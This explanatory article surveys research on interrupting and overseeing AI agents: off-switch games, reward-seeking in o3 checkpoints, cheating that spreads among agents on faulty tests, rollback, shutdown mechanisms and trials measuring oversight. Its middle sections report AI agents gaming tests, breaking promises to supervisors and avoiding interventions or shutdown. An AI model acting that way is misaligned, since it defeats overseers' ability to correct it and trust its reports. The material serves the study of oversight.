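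"Interruptibility" now often has a broader meaning. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. The warehouse robot stops whenever someone presses the button, so it could meet this definition and still learn to stay indoors.

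### Interrupting one agent can change another

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind. Both cars learn from rewards for arriving quickly and penalties for following too closely. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward lost through delay. Adam's brakes still work, but he may be afraid to use them when there is snow on the road.

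This is a thought experiment, but El Mhamdi and colleagues also proved that the problem can arise in a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. If a person keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first earns nothing when it chooses 0, so its estimate of the value of choosing 0 falls even though nobody interrupted it. Using Q-learning for both agents doesn't prevent this if each learns only about its own actions.

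El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that two remedies work under their assumptions. In the first, each agent observes what all the others did and learns values for combinations of actions, which takes much more computation when there are many agents. In the second, every agent receives a signal when any agent is interrupted and leaves that step out of its learning.

Leaving interrupted steps out of the data is safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on the outcome the agent is trying to learn about. Suppose staff fetch the warehouse robot only after rain starts, and the robot discards those trips. Its remaining data cover only dry weather, so it would greatly underestimate the chance of getting wet.

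### When would an agent accept being switched off?

A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a positive reason to allow interruptions. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative.

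| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so it is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

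Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability m, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − m) − 0.4 × 10 × m = 6 − 10m

This is better than acting at once only if m is below 40%. The next table repeats the calculation for more confident robots.

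| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | Highest m at which waiting is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

In this example, the robot has a reason to wait only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than its own plan is. A worse bad outcome would give it a reason to wait even for a less reliable human. At 95% confidence, if that outcome were −100 instead of −10, the human error rate below which waiting is better would rise from 5% to about 34%.

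Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive therefore depends on the robot being uncertain and the human's decisions being informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

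False overrides weaken the case for waiting. In the model, bypassing an unreliable human benefits that human only if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose the robot is 95% confident that an action is good when the true chance is 60%, and the human is wrong 10% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9 on average and waiting 8.5, so it acts. The true averages are 2 for acting and 5 for waiting. Making the robot extremely uncertain isn't a good solution, because it then can't identify which actions are worth proposing.

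These results also depend on what the robot and the human know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the robot has private information, it sometimes avoids shutdown under the best joint strategy, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can even make the robot defer less to the human.

The original game is played only once, so it doesn't show how a robot would respond to a series of human mistakes. If the game were repeated, the robot could estimate m from earlier overrides, and a run of bad overrides might make it less willing to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves the repeated game to later research. These results all concern idealised agents, and none measures how readily a current model accepts being switched off.

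### Corrections as training data

People who train robots often let the robot work, take over when it makes a mistake, and add their own actions to its training data. *AutoIntervene* (2026) used targeted corrections of this kind to raise robots' average success rate across seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points. It did better than training on additional complete demonstrations and used about 74% less additional recorded control time. Corrections are useful partly because they start from the robot's own failures. Expert demonstrations rarely include such situations, according to *RaC* (2025).

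Human corrections provide training data only for the situations in which someone stepped in. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) describe a robot that drifts off its path and towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the data show how to avoid hitting a tree, but may not show how to avoid drifting. In their experiments, delayed interventions were less useful for training than prompt ones. They also note that supervisors may wait longer to step in as the robot improves, because they trust it to recover. The supervisors in their experiments sometimes waited to see whether the robot would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.

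The corrections may also be wrong. Take the overseer from the earlier break-even example, who reduces an AI's errors from 500 to 450 in 10,000 outputs. Doing so takes 490 overrides:

- 240 replace a wrong answer with the right one.
- 60 replace a wrong answer with another wrong one.
- 190 replace a right answer with a wrong one.

So 51% of the overrides would teach the wrong answer. If the developer also treated every untouched output as correct, the 200 errors the overseer missed would enter the training data as good examples. Oversight can reduce harm today but still produce poor training data, unless someone checks the corrections before using them.

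Another approach is to train the system to avoid interventions by penalising each one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tests this on a simulated lander with a supervisor that stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. It did land when the training method also kept it close to its earlier policy, which contained some information about the task. Penalising interventions alone worked well only when the interventions were informative enough to distinguish good behaviour from avoidance. A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved.

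### Learning what the grader rewards

Language models also learn from automated graders, which score their answers during reinforcement learning. A model can earn high scores by learning the intended behaviour or by learning what the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one training run without safety training, and further trained copies of each on invented documents about what various authorities wanted. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

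In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 tests. The model became more likely to side with the grader during training, while its choices changed much less when other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, were in conflict. But the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of their four main coding tests.

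The researchers considered other explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and judged that none accounted for the results. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so other training methods might not have this effect. The graders were automated, so the study didn't test the effect of occasional corrections by people. A similar problem could arise if developers turned such corrections into rewards, because the model might learn when someone was likely to object. Penalising only visible misconduct can also teach a model to hide its misconduct, according to earlier research summarised in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

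### A rejected cheat can still spread

All the agents in Vaid's own experiments used released models with fixed weights, so any change in behaviour came from what they read while working. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it.

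When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In one experiment with teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid changed only the cheat's label to "rejected", agents copied it less often, but most still did. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

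In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. This is about five times the rate among agents working alone, although that rate comes from a different experiment.

Rejecting the cheat was better for the team than accepting it, but much worse than if the other agents had never seen it. Rejection was a partial intervention because it blocked the submission but left a working example in the record. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission and the code shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

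Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

The results varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates don't measure how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

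The effect could carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would also remove most of the effect for agents already at work.

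## Which ways of intervening add the least risk?

The best way to intervene depends largely on what happens when the system stops. A person can stop an agent that is drafting a report at any moment and take an hour to decide what to do next. But a pilot who switched off all the aircraft's systems at cruising altitude would make matters much worse.

### When "just stop it" fails

The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) distinguishes systems that people can turn off without undesirable consequences from systems that are safe only if they keep operating until they reach a state of minimum risk. A driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over. A ship may need several days to reach port, or may be able to stay where it is until help arrives.

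Office software can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 salaries of £2,000 each, and someone stops it after 600. The other 400 employees are unpaid, and if someone restarts the run from the beginning, 600 people receive a second salary, at a cost of £1.2 million. Unless the payments are wrong, letting the agent finish is probably safer. But if each payment had its own reference number and the bank rejected duplicates, anyone could stop the run and restart it without paying people twice. Designers can therefore create safe states where a system would otherwise have none.

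Systems that have to keep going are the hardest to trust, according to the University of York post, because engineers must show that these systems can continue safely even after a failure, including a failure of the AI. A car whose AI is misreading the road can't safely rely on the same AI to find a place to pull over. A separate, simpler controller could stop the car, but engineers would have to build and test it, and the car might stop in a worse place.

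A person can override a system only with enough time, knowledge and skill. According to the post, if any of these is missing, people can control the system only by deciding beforehand whether to deploy it.

### Handing control over and back

The accidents on Flight 3838 and Flight 140 are good reasons to let only one party act on a given control at a time. Airline pilots already do this with each other: one announces the handover and the other confirms it. The button on the Falcon's control wheel served the same purpose for the pilot and the autopilot. For an agent, software could lock a file while a person edits it. The lock would keep the two from undoing each other's work, but the agent would have to wait. A person who takes over completely also loses the automation's help. The evidence comes mainly from accidents, so it shows how shared control can fail but not how many accidents a clear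 transfer would prevent.

Holding control for a minimum time before handing it back lets the system settle, as the dwell-time calculations require. Engineers also use *hysteresis*, which means setting different thresholds for taking control and returning it. Suppose an operator takes over a boiler when it goes above 80 degrees and hands it back when it falls below 80. If the readings are 79, 81, 79, 82, 78, 81, 77 and 74, control changes hands six times. If the operator instead waits until the boiler falls below 75 before handing it back, control changes hands only twice.

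A hold time may keep a controller who is making things worse, like the T-38's pilot, in charge for longer, so it needs an exception for such cases. Control theory supports both methods, though its proofs concern automatic switching.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes that interventions should end automatically after a set time or event, and that the system should clearly show when it returns to automatic operation. People then can't forget to switch the automation back on or wrongly believe they have done so, which removes one source of mode confusion.

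However, an intervention that ends by itself can end too early. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver pauses a car's automatic parking while a group of preschoolers walks past. If the pause lasts 30 seconds and one child dawdles, the car starts moving with the child still nearby. It would be safer to end the pause when the area is clear, if the car can detect this reliably. Otherwise, the driver should have to confirm that it's clear.

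### Showing what is about to happen

A person who pauses one part of a system needs to know what the other parts are still doing. On 4 March 2026, a pause caused high error rates in some of OpenAI's services for about 30 minutes. A protective circuit breaker had halted some of the scheduling operations that allocate computing capacity to models (OpenAI, 2026), but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information about that capacity. When the breaker no longer held the changes back, they all ran at once and temporarily took many of the programs that run the models out of service.

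This resembles integrator wind-up, since commands accumulated during a pause and took effect together when it ended. A protective mechanism caused the pause, not human error. Engineers helped end the disruption by reassigning capacity to the affected models by hand.

OpenAI said it was making circuit breakers' status easier to see and adding safeguards against running large batches of queued actions after a long pause. If 60 changes are waiting and each takes a different one of 100 servers offline for five minutes, running them together removes 60% of capacity for five minutes. Running them one at a time never removes more than 1%, but takes five hours. Some changes will be out of date by the time they run, so the software should check each one again first.

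Herrmann says an interface for intervening should let people look at selected parts of the process, show them which interventions are possible, and make an intervention quick to start, end and sometimes revise. People also need to know why the automation is going wrong. For example, if a parking car is about to roll onto a tree's roots, the driver should be able to tell whether a camera is dirty or the software has misread a clear picture.

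Some of this information should come from outside the system. The University of York post warns that people who depend on the system for all their knowledge may just click "OK" whenever it proposes an action. A judge who receives an AI's sentencing recommendation can consult case law, but someone who sees only an agent's summary of its work has little to check it against.

More information takes time to read and may not change what people do, as with the annotations in the intensive-care experiment. A display therefore needs testing with the people who will use it.

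### Undoing work and resuming it

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that people can return to, and a *rollback* is the act of returning to it. Checkpoints limit how much work an interruption can spoil, but saving them takes time. Suppose saving takes c minutes, the agent saves every T minutes, and interruptions that require a rollback happen once every M minutes on average. A rollback then loses about half an interval of work, so the share of time lost is roughly

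c/T + T/(2M)

The agent loses the least time when the interval between saves is T = √(2cM), where c is the time a save takes and M is the time between rollbacks. If saving takes one minute and rollbacks happen every 200 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, and the agent loses about 10% of its time. It would lose about 21% if it saved every five minutes or every 80.

This counts only lost time. The online shop in the earlier example lost orders whenever its data was split between two databases, so restoring a checkpoint from halfway through the move would have returned it to a harmful state. Google Cloud's proposed "agent undo stacks" would group actions into chunks that people can reverse as a unit, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe in the agent-safety companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. For the shop, the whole move would be one chunk.

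A rollback has to restore the agent's memory as well as the data it changed. If someone restores the old database but leaves the agent's notes listing three tables as already moved, the agent may skip those tables. Bengio and colleagues recommend memory checkpoints partly for this reason, and they assign responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in.

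Irreversible actions need a check beforehand because rollback can't undo them, as with an email that someone has already read. Singapore's framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, suggests requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when the agent behaves unusually, and when it reaches limits set by users. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for agents on its public interface, a person reviewing only those would make about eight decisions per 1,000 actions. That would greatly reduce approval fatigue, but it depends on the software identifying which actions are irreversible.

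Grigorev's case is evidence both for and against relying on rollback. The course platform's database was restored, but this took 24 hours and help from Amazon's staff.

If the agent carries on after an interruption, the person should describe the whole change. "Store prices in pence" leaves the agent to work out what this means for tables it has already moved. A better instruction is "Store prices in pence in all five tables, and convert the products table you have already moved before you continue." The agent that left the old starting point in its map search had been told the new one, so knowing about a change isn't enough to make an agent revise earlier work.

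Wu and colleagues improved models' accuracy by adding a note confirming that a correction came from the user. The note did not spell out the correction's consequences, so their result only indirectly supports describing them. To write such a description, a person must also know what the agent has already done. The agent can list the steps it plans to redo, but someone should check the list against the actual files.

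### Stopping linked systems

The market halts of August 2015 suggest that people should stop interdependent parts of a system together. Suppose one agent writes code, another releases it to a website and a third watches the site for faults. Stopping only the first agent could lead the second to release half-finished code. Stopping all three would prevent this but leave the site unwatched, so it is better to stop the first two and leave the third running.

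To coordinate a stop, someone must know the dependencies before anything goes wrong. A coordinated stop also interrupts more useful work and could do more damage if it is a mistake. The market halts are only weak evidence that coordination helps.

Overseers can also limit the damage before stopping anything. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's "containment ladder", in which the response to a problem can start with slowing an agent's tool use, then cut off sensitive resources, and end with a permanent shutdown. If an agent is slowed from one action every two seconds to one every 20, it takes about three actions instead of 30 while a person spends a minute deciding what to do. But if the agent is halfway through moving the shop's data, slowing it also prolongs the period in which orders fail.

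### Drills

According to the University of York post, people are likely to carry out an intervention more effectively the more often they practise it. In the 737 study, experience helped with everyday modes but not with the aborted take-off, which suggests that drills should concentrate on rare failures. Drills also require a procedure to practise, and Knight Capital's staff had none for halting the order system.

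If the automation failed in every drill, people would learn to override it too readily. In some drills, the automation should behave correctly but look alarming, so that the right response is to leave it alone. Drills take staff time, and practising on a live system can cause the disruption that drills are meant to prevent. The pilots differed in experience and were not in a trial of drills, so we can't tell from the study how much a drill would help.

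### Checking one override in advance

The remedies can conflict with each other, so designers need a way to work out which ones a particular intervention requires. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then ask four questions about each command, whether a machine or a person gives it:

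- Could it be dangerous not to give the command?
- Could it be dangerous to give it?
- Could it be dangerous to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it be dangerous to stop it too soon or continue it for too long?

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. An email that seems to come from a supplier asks for payment into a new bank account, and the agent updates its records. A clerk suspects fraud and can override the agent by sending payments to the old account until the supplier confirms the change.

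| The override is... | What could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent pays a fraudster | Hold every payment to a changed account until a clerk decides |
| Given wrongly | The email was genuine, and the supplier has stopped using the old account | Phone the supplier on a number from before the email |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent has already paid the new account, so the clerk pays the invoice a second time | Show which payments the agent has sent, and let only one party pay each invoice |
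| Stopped too soon | The override expires overnight and the agent pays the fraudster | End the override when the supplier replies, not at a set time |

An override can also last too long. If nobody removes the clerk's correction after the supplier confirms the change, payments keep going to the wrong account.

The analysts then ask what could lead to each of these mistakes. The clerk might pay twice because the screen updates only once an hour and still shows the agent's payment as waiting. Updating the screen more often would then help more than telling the clerk to be more careful.

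STPA covers the dangers of failing to intervene as well as those of intervening badly, so it isn't biased for or against intervention. It doesn't estimate how often each mistake will happen. For example, holding every payment to a changed account would stop some fraud but delay some genuine payments, and the company can't decide from STPA alone whether that is worthwhile. Analysts can also overlook ways an override could go wrong.

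### What rules and companies ask for

Laws and company policies mostly concern whether people can intervene. The requirements described below don't ask anyone to show that intervening lowers harm.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making this a legal aim. *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

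A button that cut the power to a moving car would not satisfy that last phrase. Article 14 doesn't require a test of whether people use these powers well, but the Act's separate rules on risk management do require providers to test high-risk systems. A provider could include oversight in those tests, though Article 14 doesn't require measuring the net effect of oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to start. It delays them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write detailed standards, which could call for evidence about how well overseers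 perform. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how companies should provide the required human.

The non-binding companion to the Singapore Consensus accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent working on a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, closer oversight of risky or irreversible actions, and looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Bengio and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which of these practices work in real use. They also want shutdown mechanisms to work outside the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't interfere with them.

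In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a mechanism of this kind, a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a stopped job's next generation request is refused. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, all requests are refused by default. The system covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while its public services have separate arrangements.

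Refusing further output stops the model from issuing new commands but wouldn't by itself stop a program the model had already started. The 35 seconds also begin only after the decision to stop. In September, The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff paused an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If staff used the full 30 minutes, the decision would take about 50 times as long as the stop. 凤凰网 reports that by November, monitoring models could pause some jobs directly. This should shorten the wait but could also produce more false stops.

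The 35-second limit measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether the stops prevent harm. OpenAI has said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, but calls this an aspiration. Such a case could include evidence about interventions.

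Microsoft's draft code of conduct places duties on its own models, barring them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

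A model that follows this rule would not bypass a person's override to finish a task, which removes one danger. But a failed task can still leave things in an unsafe state. If the payroll agent had made 600 payments when it reached a rule it couldn't satisfy, it would need to stop, record whom it had paid, and tell someone.

### The case for a simple stop

People who favour simple stop powers can reply that elaborate handover rules take too long in an emergency. A person who must first read a list of pending actions, find the last checkpoint and confirm who has authority may stop a dangerous agent too late. China's AI safety framework, which Bengio and colleagues cite, calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. The US AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in September, would let the homeland security secretary order a model's shutdown after certain incidents, according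 to The Next Web.

Whether to check before stopping depends on how fast harm is accumulating. Let r be the harm per minute while the agent runs, t the length of the check in minutes, p the probability that an immediate stop would leave the system in a bad state, and H the harm that would do. If the check reliably prevents that harm, it is worth the delay only if

p × H > r × t

Suppose an agent is leaking 100 customer records a minute and the check takes three minutes, so 300 records leak during the check. If an immediate stop has a 10% chance of doing damage as bad as leaking 2,000 records, its expected damage equals a leak of 200 records, and the person should stop the agent at once. If the chance is 20%, the expected damage equals a leak of 400 records, and the person should check first.

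Nobody can estimate these numbers while records are leaking, so the designers have to decide in advance. If a system is safe when stopped, they can make stopping immediate and require checks only before it restarts. Hold times, descriptions of the change and reviews of pending actions then delay only the return to automation. This approach fits Grigorev's agent, OpenAI's capacity system and the Waymo car in Austin. All three did little or no harm while stopped, and the trouble came when they resumed.

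When a system isn't safe to simply stop, pressing a button can instead start a procedure that its designers have already tested. In a self-driving car, for example, the button can make the car pull over, so the person can still intervene immediately without stopping the car in the middle of a junction.

Making an agent easy to stop also makes false stops more likely. A false stop wastes a few minutes if the agent is drafting a report, but even a short one could lead to a death if the agent is allocating ambulances. Operators of an ambulance system therefore need a backup dispatcher who can take over immediately.

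## What comparison would show whether oversight helps or harms?

Most of the evidence for those remedies comes from theory and accidents, which can't measure how much harm a particular oversight arrangement prevents. Measuring that requires comparing the arrangement with an alternative, called the comparator. The *net effect of oversight* is the expected harm with the arrangement minus the expected harm under the comparator, so a positive number means oversight adds risk.

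Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are hard and 900 are easy. If nobody intervenes, 30% of the hard jobs and 1% of the easy ones end in harm. Overseers intervene in 80 of the hard jobs, which lowers the rate of harm in those jobs to 20%, and in 20 of the easy ones, which raises the rate in those to 5%.

| Runs | Number | Expected harms if left alone | Expected harms with oversight |
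|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, someone intervenes | 80 | 24 | 16 |
| Hard, nobody intervenes | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Easy, someone intervenes | 20 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Easy, nobody intervenes | 880 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 39 | 31.8 |

Compared with no intervention, the net effect is 31.8 − 39 = −7.2, so oversight prevents about seven harms.

A different comparator can change the answer. Suppose the overseers could have stopped the agent completely in the same 100 runs, and that stopping leads to harm in 10% of hard runs and 2% of easy ones, counting any damage from unfinished work. Expected harms would then be 8 + 0.4 + 14.8 = 23.2, and the net effect of the partial interventions compared with a full stop would be +8.6. If a full takeover would have led to harm in 25% of the hard runs and 5% of the easy ones, expected harms would be 35.8 and the net effect −4. In this example, the partial interventions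 lead to less expected harm than no intervention or a full takeover, but more than a full stop.

### Why override logs mislead

In the company's log, harm followed 17% of interventions and only 1.6% of other runs, but this tenfold difference doesn't show that intervening is dangerous. People step in when things are already going wrong, so hard runs made up 80% of the runs with an intervention and about 2% of the rest. This is *confounding*: difficulty makes both intervention and harm more likely, so the two occur together even when intervening helps.

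A log can also make oversight look better than it is. Suppose the overseers had avoided the hard runs and intervened in 100 easy ones, raising the rate of harm in those runs from 1% to 2%. Harm would then have followed 2% of interventions and 4.2% of other runs. Intervening would have looked protective even though it had added one harm.

Comparing hard runs with hard runs and easy runs with easy runs gives the right answer in the main example only because, within each group, the overseers chose where to intervene without regard to risk. In practice, they might intervene in the riskiest of the hard runs after noticing something the log doesn't record.

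Separating hard runs from easy ones is still useful, because the total doesn't show that interventions prevented eight harms in the hard runs but added 0.8 in the easy ones. If the overseers had left the easy runs alone, expected harms would have been 31 instead of 31.8.

### Randomising whole arrangements

The most direct way to avoid confounding is to assign people or jobs to oversight arrangements at random. Hard jobs are then spread evenly on average, so the difference in harm between arrangements estimates the net effect.

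*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested four arrangements this way, with 248 people using a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as making payments and choosing flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could intervene while it carried the plan out, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows how often the agent got the right result.

| Task | Neither | Intervene during the task | Edit the plan | Both |
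|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| One with a perfect plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| One with a flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| One where the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The averages did not differ significantly, but the results on individual tasks did. Letting people edit a plan that was already perfect made the result worse. In another task, the plan was flawed because it combined two actions into one step, so the agent missed a payment unless someone fixed the plan.

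Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the averages still depend on the mix of tasks. The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with imperfect ones. An agent whose plans were usually right would give people more chances to do damage by intervening. This design also can't show which of a person's interventions caused a failure.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended whether a judge should release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail, and the researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. With or without it, the judge made significantly fewer mistakes than the algorithm alone would have made in predicting who would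 miss court or commit a violent crime.

The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if it had. Its results could differ from the judge's only in cases where the two disagreed. The records show how people behaved when the judge released them and the algorithm recommended bail, but not how people would have behaved without bail when the judge demanded it and the algorithm recommended release.

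The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and disagreed with it in 232. The outcome is known for 162 of those disagreements and unknown for the other 70. The best case for the algorithm is that all 70 people would have behaved well, and the worst is that all would have behaved badly. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this method and got a range narrow enough to support their conclusion.

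### Withholding single overrides

Another approach is to let people decide when to override, record each decision, and randomly choose which overrides take effect. Someone wanted to step in in every case, so comparing the overrides that took effect with those that didn't isolates what overriding achieved. Randomly ignoring a real ambulance dispatcher would be reckless, so high-stakes systems need a simulation. There appear to be no published simulations of this kind with people overseeing AI agents, but the online fashion retailer Zalando has tried randomizing overrides with real prices.

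*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at Zalando, where an algorithm sets prices and managers can override it with a larger discount. The first experiment covered the half of overrides that a forecast rated worst. The company blocked a random selection of these for 15 days without telling the managers who proposed them. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%.

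The second experiment covered the whole range of products for 13 days. Blocking every override had no significant effect on profit, because the good and bad ones roughly cancelled out. Blocking the better-rated half reduced profit. Someone who saw only the first experiment might have concluded that managers should never override the algorithm. A similar pattern appears in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), where overrides at a car-parts retailer lowered profit overall but did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing.

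Two weeks of profit may understate the value of a discount that clears unwanted stock, since part of the benefit could come later. The managers didn't know about the first experiment, which kept their behaviour natural, but the results therefore don't show how they would behave if they knew that the company might block their decisions. With that knowledge, some might stop looking for mistakes.

### Replaying the same moment

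Software can sometimes return an agent to an earlier state and run it twice from there, once with the intervention and once without. Both runs start from the same state, so neither begins with a harder task.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) made this comparison with agents handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. Another AI model supervised each run and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. The researchers then restored the earlier state and ran the agent five times with the replacement and five times with its original action.

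The repeats are necessary because agents behave partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the result of an intervention as a distribution of outcomes, not a single one. When Canale and Soulis replayed failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% succeeded. Without the control runs, a useless correction would have appeared to cause these successes.

Five supervisors each watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. Their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points. Each supervisor also intervened in one to eight of the successful runs, with almost no effect on the average result.

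A correction made things worse in a separate test, where models looked for the mistake in a run that had already failed. The agent's only error was a missing or incomplete email, but one model changed a correct refund of €2.66 to €12.26. The agent succeeded in three of five replays with the original refund and in none with the changed one.

These scores don't estimate the net effect of oversight in ordinary use, because the researchers selected runs with stable outcomes, and 71% of the runs they showed supervisors were heading for failure. The supervisors also weren't people. Researchers could replay a person's recorded override too, but they couldn't reset the person, and someone who has seen how a run ends would oversee it differently the second time.

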